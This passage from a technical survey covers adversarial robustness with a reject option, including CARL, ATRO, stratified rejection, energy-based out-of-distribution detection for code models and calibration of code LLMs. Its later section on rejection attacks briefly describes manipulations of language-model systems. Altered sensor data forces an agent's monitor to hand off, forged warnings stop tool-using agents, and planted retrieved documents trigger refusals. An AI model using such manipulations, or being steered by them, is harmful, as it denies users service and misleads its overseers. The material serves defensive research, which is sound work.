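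When a prediction depends on too many names for a complete check, another option is interval bound propagation. It replaces each name with a range of numbers wide enough to cover every name in the vocabulary, then computes the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If the correct type scores highest even in the worst case, no renaming can change the answer. The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so the method may fail to prove that a safe answer is safe. Bielik and Vechev considered it an open problem to make such methods precise enough for realistic networks. They did not report how many of their models' answers depend on few enough names for a complete check.

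## Image classifiers that reject attacked inputs, and the cost of a rejection

At a payoff of 1, Bielik and Vechev's loss does not penalize the model when an edit makes it abstain. Several studies of image classifiers do penalize abstaining, which they usually call rejecting the input. The attacker in these studies may change every pixel by a small amount, often at most 8/255 of the range from black to white.

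### Charging for rejected originals

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, charge for a rejection only if nobody has altered the image. They minimise

natural error + λ · adversarial error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model rejects or gets wrong. Adversarial error is the share of images for which some allowed change produces a wrong answer. The weight λ sets how much adversarial error counts. A model that rejects everything has no adversarial error, but its natural error is 100%.

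Their method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains a single network with an extra "abstain" output. The main part of its loss is

−log p_y(x) − λ · log(p_y(x′) + p_abstain(x′))

where x is the original image and x′ the attacked one. The second term is the betting loss at a payoff of 1. The first is cross-entropy on the original, which rewards only the correct label, so the network can't escape the loss by always abstaining. Adding the same term to Bielik and Vechev's loss would protect coverage, but it would also push the model to guess types that the file doesn't determine.

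During training, an attack succeeds only if it changes the input so that a wrong label scores higher than both the correct label and "abstain". Networks trained against one version of this attack were often vulnerable to another, so Laidlaw and Feizi picked a version at random each time. For the final test, they ran six versions and counted a failure if any succeeded.

They compared CARL with a simpler rule that takes an adversarially trained classifier and rejects any image too close to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Measuring that distance requires attacking the image at prediction time, which is slow. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, in percent.

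| Method | Originals right | Originals rejected | Originals wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary rule, no rejection | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Boundary rule, distance 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| Boundary rule, distance 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 82.1 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 55.2 |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 35.8 |
| CARL, λ = 4 | 54.3 | 45.3 | 0.4 | 13.9 |

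At a rejection rate of 30%, CARL made far fewer mistakes on original images than the boundary rule (1.8% against 7.0%) but more under attack. A variant of CARL's loss that multiplies two logarithms got 64.4% of original images right and had an adversarial error of 28.2%, both slightly better than the boundary rule's middle setting. The advantage on CIFAR-10 is therefore small, although the boundary rule was tested against only one kind of attack. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, CARL more than halved the adversarial error at the same natural error.

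These figures don't include forced abstentions. If an attacker makes CARL reject an image it had classified correctly, neither kind of error increases.

### A fixed cost for every rejection

Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, charge for rejecting attacked images too. They use the penalties of Chow's rule, 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed c for a rejection, with c between 0 and 1/2. Training minimises the average of

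max over x′ of (1 if the model answers x′ wrongly, c if it rejects x′, 0 otherwise)

so an attack that can only force a rejection still costs the model c. The upper limit on c comes from having two labels. A guess at the likelier label is right at least half the time, so rejecting never pays if it costs 1/2 or more. At c = 0 the model can reject everything without loss, just as it can at a payoff of 1 in the betting loss.

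In the main experiment, a network had to separate airplanes from the other CIFAR-10 images, with c = 0.3. The comparison network could also reject images but had no adversarial training. All figures are percentages.

| Attack size | Ordinary network, error | Ordinary network, rejected | ATRO, error | ATRO, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 4/255 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
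| 8/255 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 16.7 | 3.8 |

ATRO about halved the error under attack while rejecting slightly fewer images, so most of the gain came from classifying images more accurately. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain adversarial training would have achieved without a reject option.

Kato and colleagues did make that comparison with simpler models. On the small "australian" dataset, adversarial training alone had an error of 19.5% on unattacked data, while ATRO with c = 0.2 had an error of 13.1% and rejected 18.3% of the inputs. But under an attack 100 times as large as those in training, ATRO rejected nothing, because the attack had moved the inputs to where the model was confidently wrong. Its error was then 55.3%, no better than that of a model without any defence.

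A fixed cost is easy to apply to type inference. Out of every 1,000 positions, Bielik and Vechev's gated graph sequence keeps about 231 correct answers under every tried edit. Some edit makes it wrong on about 12, and on the other 757 the worst outcome is an abstention. Its average cost under attack is therefore

0.012 + 0.757 · c

The ordinary gated graph network always answers and fails on 48% of positions, so its cost is 0.48. The sequence of models whose last model always answers has a cost of 0.33.

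| Cost of an abstention | Sequence that abstains | Sequence that always answers | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Abstaining is the best of the three policies if c, the penalty for an abstention as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong type, is below about 0.42. With nine labels instead of two, c can reasonably exceed 1/2, and above about 0.62 even the ordinary network is better than the abstaining sequence. An editor that only suggests types might well be in that range, but a program that acts on the types without checking them would need a much lower c.

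### A cost that falls as the change grows

A fixed cost penalises all rejections equally. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, argue that a model should classify slightly changed images correctly but may reject heavily changed ones, which are harder to recognise. They show that CCAT, an earlier method that rejects images on which the network has low confidence, also rejects slightly changed ones. On MNIST, CCAT rejected 1.82% of unaltered images and was 75.5% robust to changes of up to 0.4 of the brightness range, counting rejections of changed images as successes. But for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected some version changed by no more than 0.02.

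To measure this, they define a rejection loss ℓ_rej(r), the cost of rejecting an image that differs from the original by r. It lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as r grows. The total robust loss is the average over original images x of

max over x′ within ε of x of cost(x′)

where ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and cost(x′) is

- 1 if the model gives x′ a wrong label
- ℓ_rej(r) if it rejects x′, with r the distance from x to x′
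- 0 if it labels x′ correctly.

The rejection loss has two versions. The step loss is 1 when the size of the change, r, is at most α₀ · ε, and 0 beyond that. The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls smoothly from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = ε.

Suppose the attacker can change an image by up to 10 units and the test set has four images. For each image, only the worst change counts.

| Worst that an attack can do | Rejection free after any change | Step loss, α₀ = 0.1 | Ramp loss, t = 1 | Rejection always costs 1 |
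|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the answer stays right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Force a rejection, with at least 8 units | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Force a rejection, with 1 unit | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Force a wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (total robust loss) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.75 |

The column that assigns every rejection a loss of 1 equals one minus the robustly correct share. Because the right loss for a rejection depends on the application, Chen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve that shows, for each size of change, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly up to that size and never misclassifies beyond it. Readers can then calculate the total loss for any rejection loss they choose.

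Their own defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), uses the boundary rule with a short distance. On CIFAR-10, they chose the distance so that the rule rejected about 5% of correctly classified, unaltered images. They attacked every method with two kinds of search, one for the smallest changes that cause a rejection and one for any allowed change that produces a wrong answer. Each search combined several attacks, including some designed for the rejection rule it targeted.

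The next table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255.

| Method | Step loss, α₀ = 0 | Step loss, α₀ = 0.05 | Ramp loss, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

At α₀ = 0.05, a rejection incurs a loss of 1 only if the change is at most 0.4 of a brightness step. Even so, CCAT's loss rose to the maximum, while the losses of the other two barely changed. CPR also had the lowest loss under attacks twice as large, at 0.781 compared with 0.849 for the best alternative. It did worse in one setting, the ramp loss with t = 2 on MNIST, where its loss was 0.130 compared with 0.075 for the best alternative. Digits are often still easy to classify after large changes, and CPR rejected too many of these changed digits.

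A simple counterpart of the boundary rule for code is to rename a few variables before answering and abstain if the predicted type changes. This takes a few extra runs of the model but no special training.

### How large is a change to a program?

Measuring type inference by total robust loss requires assigning a size to each edit. The simplest choice is to count edits, so that renaming `hex` to `color` is one edit whether the name occurs twice or forty times. Counting changed tokens would make renaming a heavily used variable a large change, so a model could reject it with little penalty even though the program still does the same thing. A third option is to measure how far the network's representation of a name moves, as Li and colleagues do to limit their attack. This distance depends on the network, so it can't be used to compare different models.

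Whether an abstention is excused should depend on how much evidence the edit removes, which none of these sizes reflects. If the code calls `substring` on a variable, the variable's type is clear after any number of renamings, but a single renaming can justify abstaining if the name was the only clue. A tester could therefore apply the full penalty to abstentions where the remaining code determines the type, and a smaller one elsewhere. To help sort the positions, the tester could check which types the TypeScript compiler can infer from the unannotated file alone.

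A bigger obstacle is that the measure always assigns a loss of 1 to rejecting an unaltered input, the same as for a wrong answer. The gated graph sequence abstains on almost 70% of unedited positions, so its total robust loss lies between 0.70 and 0.77 whatever the rejection loss for edited programs, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary network. A loss of 1 is reasonable for photographs that anyone could label, but not for types that depend on another file. For code, the loss for abstaining on an unedited program should be a separate number below 1.

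### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

In CARL's results, the networks with fewer errors under attack rejected more unaltered images. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that this trade-off holds for a fixed classifier, whichever inputs it abstains on. They define the two errors as Laidlaw and Feizi do. Enlarging the set of inputs on which the classifier abstains raises the natural error and lowers the adversarial error.

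This holds because each original input in the added region that the classifier would have labelled correctly becomes a natural error, while those it would have mislabelled were natural errors already. Under attack, every wrong answer in the region becomes a rejection, which does not count as an error. Natural error strictly rises if the region contains some original inputs that would have been labelled correctly, and error under attack strictly falls if it contains some attacked inputs that would have been mislabelled.

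The theorem assumes two labels, a fixed decision boundary, and a new abstention region that contains the old one. It doesn't apply to regions in different places, where one region can have both lower natural error and lower adversarial error than another. In a one-dimensional example, Al Makdah and colleagues found that a well-placed region had a lower adversarial error than an arbitrary one at the same natural error. They also observed the trade-off in four classifiers trained on all ten MNIST digits.

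They leave open whether moving the boundary and the region together could improve the trade-off. CARL trains the two together, and in Bielik and Vechev's preprint both errors were lower with the full method than with only adversarial training and abstention. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because refinement and further training had changed the classifier itself.

### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

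Recognising that something is wrong with an image may seem much easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage is limited. Suppose a detector labels an image x correctly and, for every change of size up to ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. It can then serve as a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

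1. Run the detector on the incoming image x′, which is at most ε/2 from x. If it answers, return that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it answers, and return that label.

The search must succeed because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly. Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 becomes a detector for changes of ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2.

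The search is far too slow for images, so the proof doesn't provide a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check published claims about detectors. Nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust just by using more computation on each prediction, so a robust detector should be as surprising as a classifier robust to changes half as large. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had reported results that implied classifiers much more robust than the best then known. For one, the reported 75% robustness to changes of 2.9 units on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 75% robustness to changes of 1.45 units, where the best known figure was 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

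Learned rejection is still useful despite this result, since withstanding changes twice as large is a real gain. The result applies only to classifiers that also answer correctly on unaltered inputs. Bielik and Vechev's gated graph sequence model answers only about 31% of unedited positions correctly, so their high robustness scores don't imply a breakthrough in classification. The result also depends on how one limits the attacker. Chen and colleagues cite work by Balcan and others on an attacker who can move inputs within a random subspace of the network's features. Classifiers that must always answer are provably vulnerable to this attacker, and abstaining can help.

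Tramèr's proof needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The number of edits between two programs does if every edit can be undone by a single edit. But Bielik and Vechev's attacker can make any number of edits. If renaming is unlimited, every renamed version can be reached from every other, and the factor of two disappears. Suppose a model is right on the original program and is either right or abstains on every renamed version. A tool could then keep renaming variables until the model answers, and the answer would be correct.

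This suggests a way to undo forced abstentions. For the gated graph sequence, such a search might recover up to 73 correct answers per 1,000 positions. It would also find the edits that turn abstentions into errors, so about 10 positions per 1,000 would get a wrong type even in programs nobody had attacked. Both figures assume that the search can undo structural edits as well as renamings. The method is inferred from Tramèr's proof and would need testing, since each answer could take hundreds of runs.

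### Attacks that aim for a rejection

An attacker can also try to cause rejections. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls this an underconfidence attack and classes it as a threat to availability, because people stop using a system that is always unsure. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that orders unnecessary tests because someone has raised the uncertainty of every patient's data. Unlike Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, an underconfidence attack doesn't require the correct labels.

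Ledda and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training already helps, because it narrows the range of uncertainty that an attacker can reach for a given image. Sournac and colleagues report less encouraging results. At an error rate of 5%, networks trained with three strong forms of adversarial training could answer only 26%, 23% and 18% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. The best of the three labelled 52% of attacked images correctly, so it could have answered more than half if its scores had ranked every right answer above every wrong one. The two findings are compatible, because an attack may move each score only a little and still put wrong answers above right ones if the scores are close together.

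*ConfGuard* (2026) reports a more direct test on a monitor for language-model agents that schedule industrial maintenance. When the monitor detects suspicious sensor data, the agent passes the decision to a person. An attacker who altered the sensor readings could force this handoff on 96.1% of queries, and the system has no defence against it. *ConfGuard* points out that such an attack is easy to notice. It would be harder to notice in code, because a type-inference model that already abstains on 70% of positions would look much the same after a few more abstentions.

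Text can have the same effect. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested three language models as tool-using agents by giving them false warnings meant to stop them from completing a task. When the warnings had forged source labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never abstained, Gemini 3 Flash abstained in 7% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 20%. Agents often checked the warning against the official record. When the attacker could change that record, abstention rose to between 93% and 100%, but abstaining was then the right response to what the record showed.

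Why a model abstains can matter as much as how often it does. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) studied language models that answer from retrieved documents, some planted by an attacker. Many of the questions the attack blocked got the reply "I don't know". When the researchers removed the instruction to use those words, most of these replies became explicit refusals, even when documents containing the answer were present. The attack had mainly triggered the models' safety training, so a better estimate of uncertainty would probably not have stopped it.

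Defences can also protect the decision to defer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) considers systems that send each query to one of several models or experts, and proposes training this choice against worst-case changes to the input. The method has to balance allocating ordinary inputs well against robustness, much as CARL does with λ.

The model's owner can cause rejections too. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes how a dishonest owner could train a model to give low confidence on a chosen group of inputs without changing its accuracy, then use the low confidence as an excuse to reject them. The proposed defence compares the model's confidence with its actual accuracy on reference data, since a model that is usually right but has low confidence is suspect. A cryptographic proof lets the owner show that the model passes this check without revealing the model.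 The same comparison could expose a code model that abstains on one company's programs without good reason, if the reference data include programs like them.

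## Rejecting unfamiliar programs with an energy score

The reject options described so far are trained on the same examples the model learns to classify. Bui and Yu (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, instead trained code models to reject out-of-distribution inputs, which are programs unlike the models' training data. Their examples of unfamiliar code came from another collection and needed no labels, so they were easy to gather.

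Bui and Yu withdrew the paper in May 2022, saying that its experiments had flaws but not specifying them. A three-page version, *Towards Robust Models of Code via Energy-Based Learning on Auxiliary Datasets* (Bui and Yu, 2022), appeared later that year with results for a single network. The method is sound enough to explain, but its reported results need checking.

### Energy as a measure of familiarity

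A classifier gives each class i a score f_i(x), which can be any real number, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_i(x))

where the sum runs over all classes. High scores produce low energy, which counts as a sign that the input is familiar. The model rejects any input whose energy is above a threshold.

Suppose a network sorts programs into three classes and gives one program the scores 10, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 22,026, 7 and 3. They add up to about 22,037, whose logarithm is 10.0, so the energy is −10.0. The table compares this program with two others.

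| Program | Scores | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 3, −5, −6 | 0.9995 | −3.0 |
| Familiar, ambiguous | 10, 10, 1 | 0.50 | −10.7 |

The first two programs have the same probabilities, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so only the energy distinguishes them. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the score for images, reports a real pair like this. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

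The ambiguous program has the lowest energy of the three, although the network is uncertain between two classes. A threshold on energy would therefore accept it, whereas Bielik and Vechev's abstain output is meant to catch this kind of uncertainty.

### A loss with two margins

Ordinary training doesn't fix the energy. Adding 5 to every score lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the probabilities, and so the cross-entropy loss, unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs anyway, but they also add two terms to the loss that control it directly. Bui and Yu adopted the same loss:

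average of −log p_y(x) over familiar programs

\+ λ · average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over familiar programs

\+ λ · average of max(0, m_out − E(x))² over unfamiliar programs

The first term is cross-entropy. The second penalises familiar programs whose energy is above the margin m_in, and the third penalises unfamiliar programs whose energy is below the margin m_out. The weight λ, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1, balances the last two terms against the first.

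The penalties separate the energies of familiar and unfamiliar programs only if m_in is lower than m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, a familiar program with energy −20 has a penalty of 3² = 9 and an unfamiliar one with energy −9 has a penalty of 4² = 16, so training lowers the first energy and raises the second.

Bui and Yu print the candidate values for m_in and m_out the wrong way round, listing −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, every program could have an energy of −10 without penalty, so the network would not learn to separate familiar programs from unfamiliar ones. The main text of Liu and colleagues' paper has the same lists, but the appendix gives the best m_in as −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and the best m_out as −5 for both. The main text must have swapped the lists, and Bui and Yu seem to have repeated the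 mistake. Their experiments probably used the right order, since the energy threshold they later chose, −15.82, lies between −23 and −5.

The score in the abstract is the negative of the energy, so a higher score for familiar programs is consistent with the formula, which gives them lower energy.

### Telling two collections of programs apart

Bui and Yu tested two tasks. In program classification, the familiar data were the 52,000 C programs of POJ104, which fall into 104 classes according to what they do. The unfamiliar data were 60,000 C programs from Project CodeNet, a collection of over 14 million code samples. In method-name prediction, the network chose a name for a Java method from a very large set of names. The familiar data were about 700,000 samples from a standard dataset, and the unfamiliar data were another 700,000 or so from CodeNet.

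They compared energy with three other scores. The first is the highest softmax probability. The second, ODIN, is the same probability computed after dividing the class scores by a constant. The third, the Mahalanobis score, measures how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training classes. The table gives each score's AUROC for program classification, in percent. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar program as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50.

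| Network | Softmax | Mahalanobis | ODIN | Energy, ordinary training | Energy, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBCNN (convolutional, on syntax trees) | 14.74 | 43.66 | 51.98 | 74.05 | 99.95 |
| TreeCaps (capsule network, on syntax trees) | 25.46 | 49.12 | 62.82 | 84.28 | 99.95 |
| Bi-LSTM (recurrent) | 9.74 | 56.45 | 48.45 | 82.34 | 95.82 |
| Transformer | 20.88 | 45.45 | 60.57 | 73.95 | 99.97 |

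TBCNN would have to reject 99.71% of the familiar programs to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones with the softmax score, and 68.62% with the energy score after ordinary training. With the new loss, it would reject none. For method names, where Bui and Yu also tested a network called Code2Vec, the new loss gave an AUROC between 91 and 97. The new loss hardly affected the main task. Classification accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points, and the F1 scores for method names rose or fell by at most 1.3 points.

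The near-perfect results are less impressive than they look because the unfamiliar programs in training and testing came from the same collection, so the network only had to learn how CodeNet differs from POJ104. Liu and colleagues set a harder test by training on one large set of outside images and testing on six others. Their average AUROC was 98.92 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data but only 88.46 with CIFAR-100.

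The softmax figures are also strange. An AUROC of 14.74 is far worse than guessing, and reversing the score would give 85.26, which is better than energy after ordinary training. Either the networks were more confident on unfamiliar programs than on familiar ones, or the evaluation used the wrong sign for the score. In *CodeS*, by contrast, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested a convolutional network on programs for tasks outside its training classes. The softmax score had an AUROC of 79 to 91 on three datasets, two of them drawn from CodeNet, and was the best of the four detectors they tried. Some of Bui and Yu's other figures look like copying errors, such as ODIN's false-alarm rate, which is exactly 74.58% for four different combinations of network and task.

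Bui and Yu also used energy as a reject option for method names. With a threshold of −15.82, TreeCaps rejected 64% of the test methods, and its F1 score rose from 39.86 on all of them to 74.38 on the remaining 36%. Rejecting the same number at random gave an F1 score of 44.34. The improvement suggests that energy can identify methods the network would name wrongly. However, the reported scores are inconsistent, because the paper's results table lists an F1 score of 47.01 for TreeCaps and 39.86 for TBCNN.

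The coverage is also in doubt. Bui and Yu chose the threshold that maximised the share of unfamiliar programs rejected minus the share of familiar ones rejected. In their detection results, TreeCaps could reject 95% of unfamiliar programs and 5.34% of familiar ones, a difference of almost 90 points. A threshold that rejects 64% of the familiar methods would give a difference of at most 36 points, even if it rejected every unfamiliar one, so it can't have been the best threshold on the same data.

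### What the edit test counts

Bui and Yu then tested resistance to five semantics-preserving edits, for method names only. The table shows the percentage of edits that changed the prediction, averaged over the five networks.

| Edit | Ordinary training | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 22.3 | 17.1 |
| Insert an unused string | 24.5 | 17.5 |
| Swap two independent statements | 20.4 | 16.7 |
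| Exchange `for` and `while` loops | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Turn `switch` into `if` | 26.6 | 19.1 |

The new loss lowered the rate for every network and every edit. The average reduction is 5.9 points, although the paper gives it as 6.7. Since the loss uses no edited programs, any gain in robustness is a side effect of training on the extra code.

The test counts changed answers rather than wrong ones. An edit that turns a wrong name into the right one counts as a failure, and a wrong name that stays the same counts as a success. This matters because the networks' F1 scores on unedited methods were only between 27 and 48. The test also doesn't apply the energy threshold, so the results include neither the share of edited programs that the model would reject nor its robustly correct share.

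Bui and Yu did not test any attack that targets the energy score. Their edits were random, and they left gradient-guided attacks to future work. An attacker could use the same two searches against the energy score as against Bielik and Vechev's abstain output, for example by inserting dead code that resembles CodeNet to force an abstention. The training does nothing specific to prevent such attacks.

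### Familiar programs with wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar code would miss some harmful edits. Energy depends on the sum of the exponentiated class scores, not on which class scores highest. If renaming a variable changes the scores from 10, 2 and 1 to 2, 10 and 1, the predicted class changes but the energy stays at −10.0, so no energy threshold can accept the original program and reject the edited one.

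An energy score may fail to reject the snippet in which `hex` is renamed to `color`, since both names are ordinary and the renamed snippet still looks like everyday code. Conversely, a program that uses a new library may be unfamiliar but easy to classify, and rejecting it loses a correct answer.

Adding edited programs to the unfamiliar training data might teach the network to reject them, but this training would make the model vulnerable to forced abstention.

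Yan, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how energy responds to small changes. They made four kinds of unusual pair, each consisting of a comment and the code it describes. For the hardest kind, they replaced one variable in the code with another, a bug that often compiles without error. Unlike a harmless renaming, this edit changes the program's behaviour, but the code looks almost the same. The table gives the AUROC for Python, in percent.

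| Unusual pairs | Energy, no unusual pairs in training | Energy loss, some in training | COOD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Stack Overflow instead of GitHub | 82.55 | 98.96 | 98.80 |
| Comment and code don't match | 62.57 | 91.18 | 99.53 |
| Words of the comment shuffled | 63.03 | 98.37 | 98.02 |
| One wrong variable in the code | 48.26 | 94.78 | 97.90 |

Without unusual pairs in the training data, the energy score was no better than guessing at detecting the wrong variable. With the energy loss, and unusual pairs making up 4% of the training data, it did well on all four kinds of unusual pair. But the test pairs were made in the same ways as the training pairs, so this doesn't show that the network would detect a kind of change that wasn't in its training data.

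The energy loss worsened performance on Yan and colleagues' main task, code search, which means finding the code that matches a description. Bui and Yu had not seen this problem on their tasks. To compute an energy, Yan and colleagues had to recast code search as a yes-or-no classification, and the search score, which is higher when the right code ranks nearer the top, fell from 69.20 to 50.11. Their own detector, COOD+, avoids this drop, with a search score of 69.69. It multiplies a measure of how well the comment matches the code by the output of a small classifier trained to recognise unusual pairs.

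### Later detectors

Detecting unfamiliar inputs matters mainly because the model may get them wrong, but a score can fail to detect inputs that the model often gets wrong, in ordinary data too. In one of Hu and colleagues' Python datasets, a network's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on programs with unusual words, but the softmax score distinguished these from familiar programs with an AUROC of only 64%. Outlier exposure, which trains on examples of unfamiliar data as Bui and Yu's method does, scored 50%.

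*Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (Wang, Lenihan and Wang, 2025) presents Prom, a tool that tries to detect likely errors directly. Prom sets aside up to 1,000 training examples with known answers. For a new program, it selects the most similar of these and checks how unusual the model's prediction would be among them. Four versions of this check vote on whether to reject the prediction. Across 13 models and five tasks, Prom rejected 96% of the wrong predictions on average and 14% of the correct ones.

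Some results were weaker than the averages. When models trained on security bugs from 2013 to 2020 had to classify bugs from 2021 to 2023, their accuracy fell to 13.5%. Prom caught every error, but a rule that rejected every prediction would have done the same. Prom also caught every error on the task of predicting whether a program would run faster on a CPU or a GPU, but only 58% of its decisions to accept or reject were right. Even so, labelling up to 5% of the rejected bugs and retraining the bug classifiers on them raised their accuracy from 13.5% to 72.5%. None of these tests involved someone editing programs to deceive Prom.

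Standard uncertainty scores worked less well in *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), where four of them separated right from wrong predictions on vulnerability detection with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. A detector can also fail on new data. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a detector trained on the internal activations of the language model gpt-oss-20b predicted whether the model had judged a program correctly, with an AUROC of 0.83 on the benchmark used to train it and 0.48 on another.

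Rathnasuriya and Yang propose rewriting a doubtful program instead of rejecting it. Their system tries semantics-preserving edits, such as renaming variables, and keeps the version with the best reliability score. This raised the accuracy of CodeBERT, a pretrained code model, from 63.36% to 71.52%, but took 50 to 59 seconds per program. Adjusting the network's internal representation of the program instead took two to three seconds and raised accuracy to 76.75%. Both methods, like the repeated renaming that Tramèr's proof suggests, could recover answers lost to a forced abstention, but they could also produce confident wrong answers. This risk may be large, because the search relies on the same kind of score that did little better than guessing at finding errors.

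## Abstention in large language models that classify and write code

Bielik and Vechev trained one small network to predict types, withstand edits and abstain. Most current code models are large language models that read a whole file as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and researchers tend to work on their robustness and abstention separately. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes adversarial training on edited programs as the main defence for robustness. To add abstention, researchers usually take a finished model, score each answer and choose a threshold. This avoids retraining a model with billions of parameters, and some of the scores work even when the model's internals are hidden. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this kind of abstention, but none included deliberate edits in its main experiments.

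### Confidence and actual error rates

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers, so that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

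where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) asked whether better calibration leads to better abstention. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models, including CodeBERT, StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B, on two classification tasks. In vulnerability detection, the model decides whether a C function from FFmpeg or QEMU has a security flaw. In defect prediction, it decides whether a program from CodeChef, a programming-contest site, works, gives wrong output, runs out of time or crashes. The models classified 60% to 64% of the functions and 76% to 85% of the programs correctly.

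The researchers computed 13 uncertainty scores for each model, such as the highest softmax probability and the disagreement among several trained copies of the model. They then recalibrated the scores on held-out data in three ways. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant, Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

They judged abstention by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). The model rejects its least certain predictions first, and the AUARC is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates.

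| | Vulnerability detection | Defect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ECE before recalibration | 1.8% to 48.7% | Up to 72.1% |
| ECE after Platt scaling or isotonic regression | Often 0.4% to 8.6% | Mostly below 10% |
| AUARC of most scores before recalibration | 0.681 to 0.754 | 0.885 to 0.927 |
| AUARC after recalibration | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

Recalibration made the scores far more accurate as probabilities but hardly changed which predictions the model would reject, because temperature and Platt scaling keep the predictions in the same order. At 80% coverage, for example, the model accepts the same 80% of predictions before and after recalibration. A model that gave every prediction a confidence of 0.63 and was right 63% of the time would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its scores could not be used to choose which predictions to reject.

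Isotonic regression can make abstention harder because it fits a step function, which gives every prediction on the same step the same score. If the threshold falls on a wide step, the model accepts some of those predictions at random. On defect prediction, isotonic regression lowered the ECE of one CodeBERT score from 72.13% to 0.10%. Across the models, that type of score still had an AUARC of only 0.772 to 0.843, well below the best scores.

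CodeBERT has an AUARC of about 0.754 on vulnerability detection. Rejecting predictions at random would give 0.633, which is CodeBERT's accuracy at full coverage. Rejecting every wrong prediction before any correct one would give p · (1 − ln p), or about 0.92 for an accuracy p of 0.633. CodeBERT's confidence scores therefore achieve about 40% of the possible improvement over random rejection. That is enough to help a reviewer decide which functions to check first, but not enough to let a tool act on the confident predictions unsupervised.

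Rathnasuriya and Yang mention adversarial changes to code as something that deployed models may face, and leave them to future work.

### Trained abstention as a proposal

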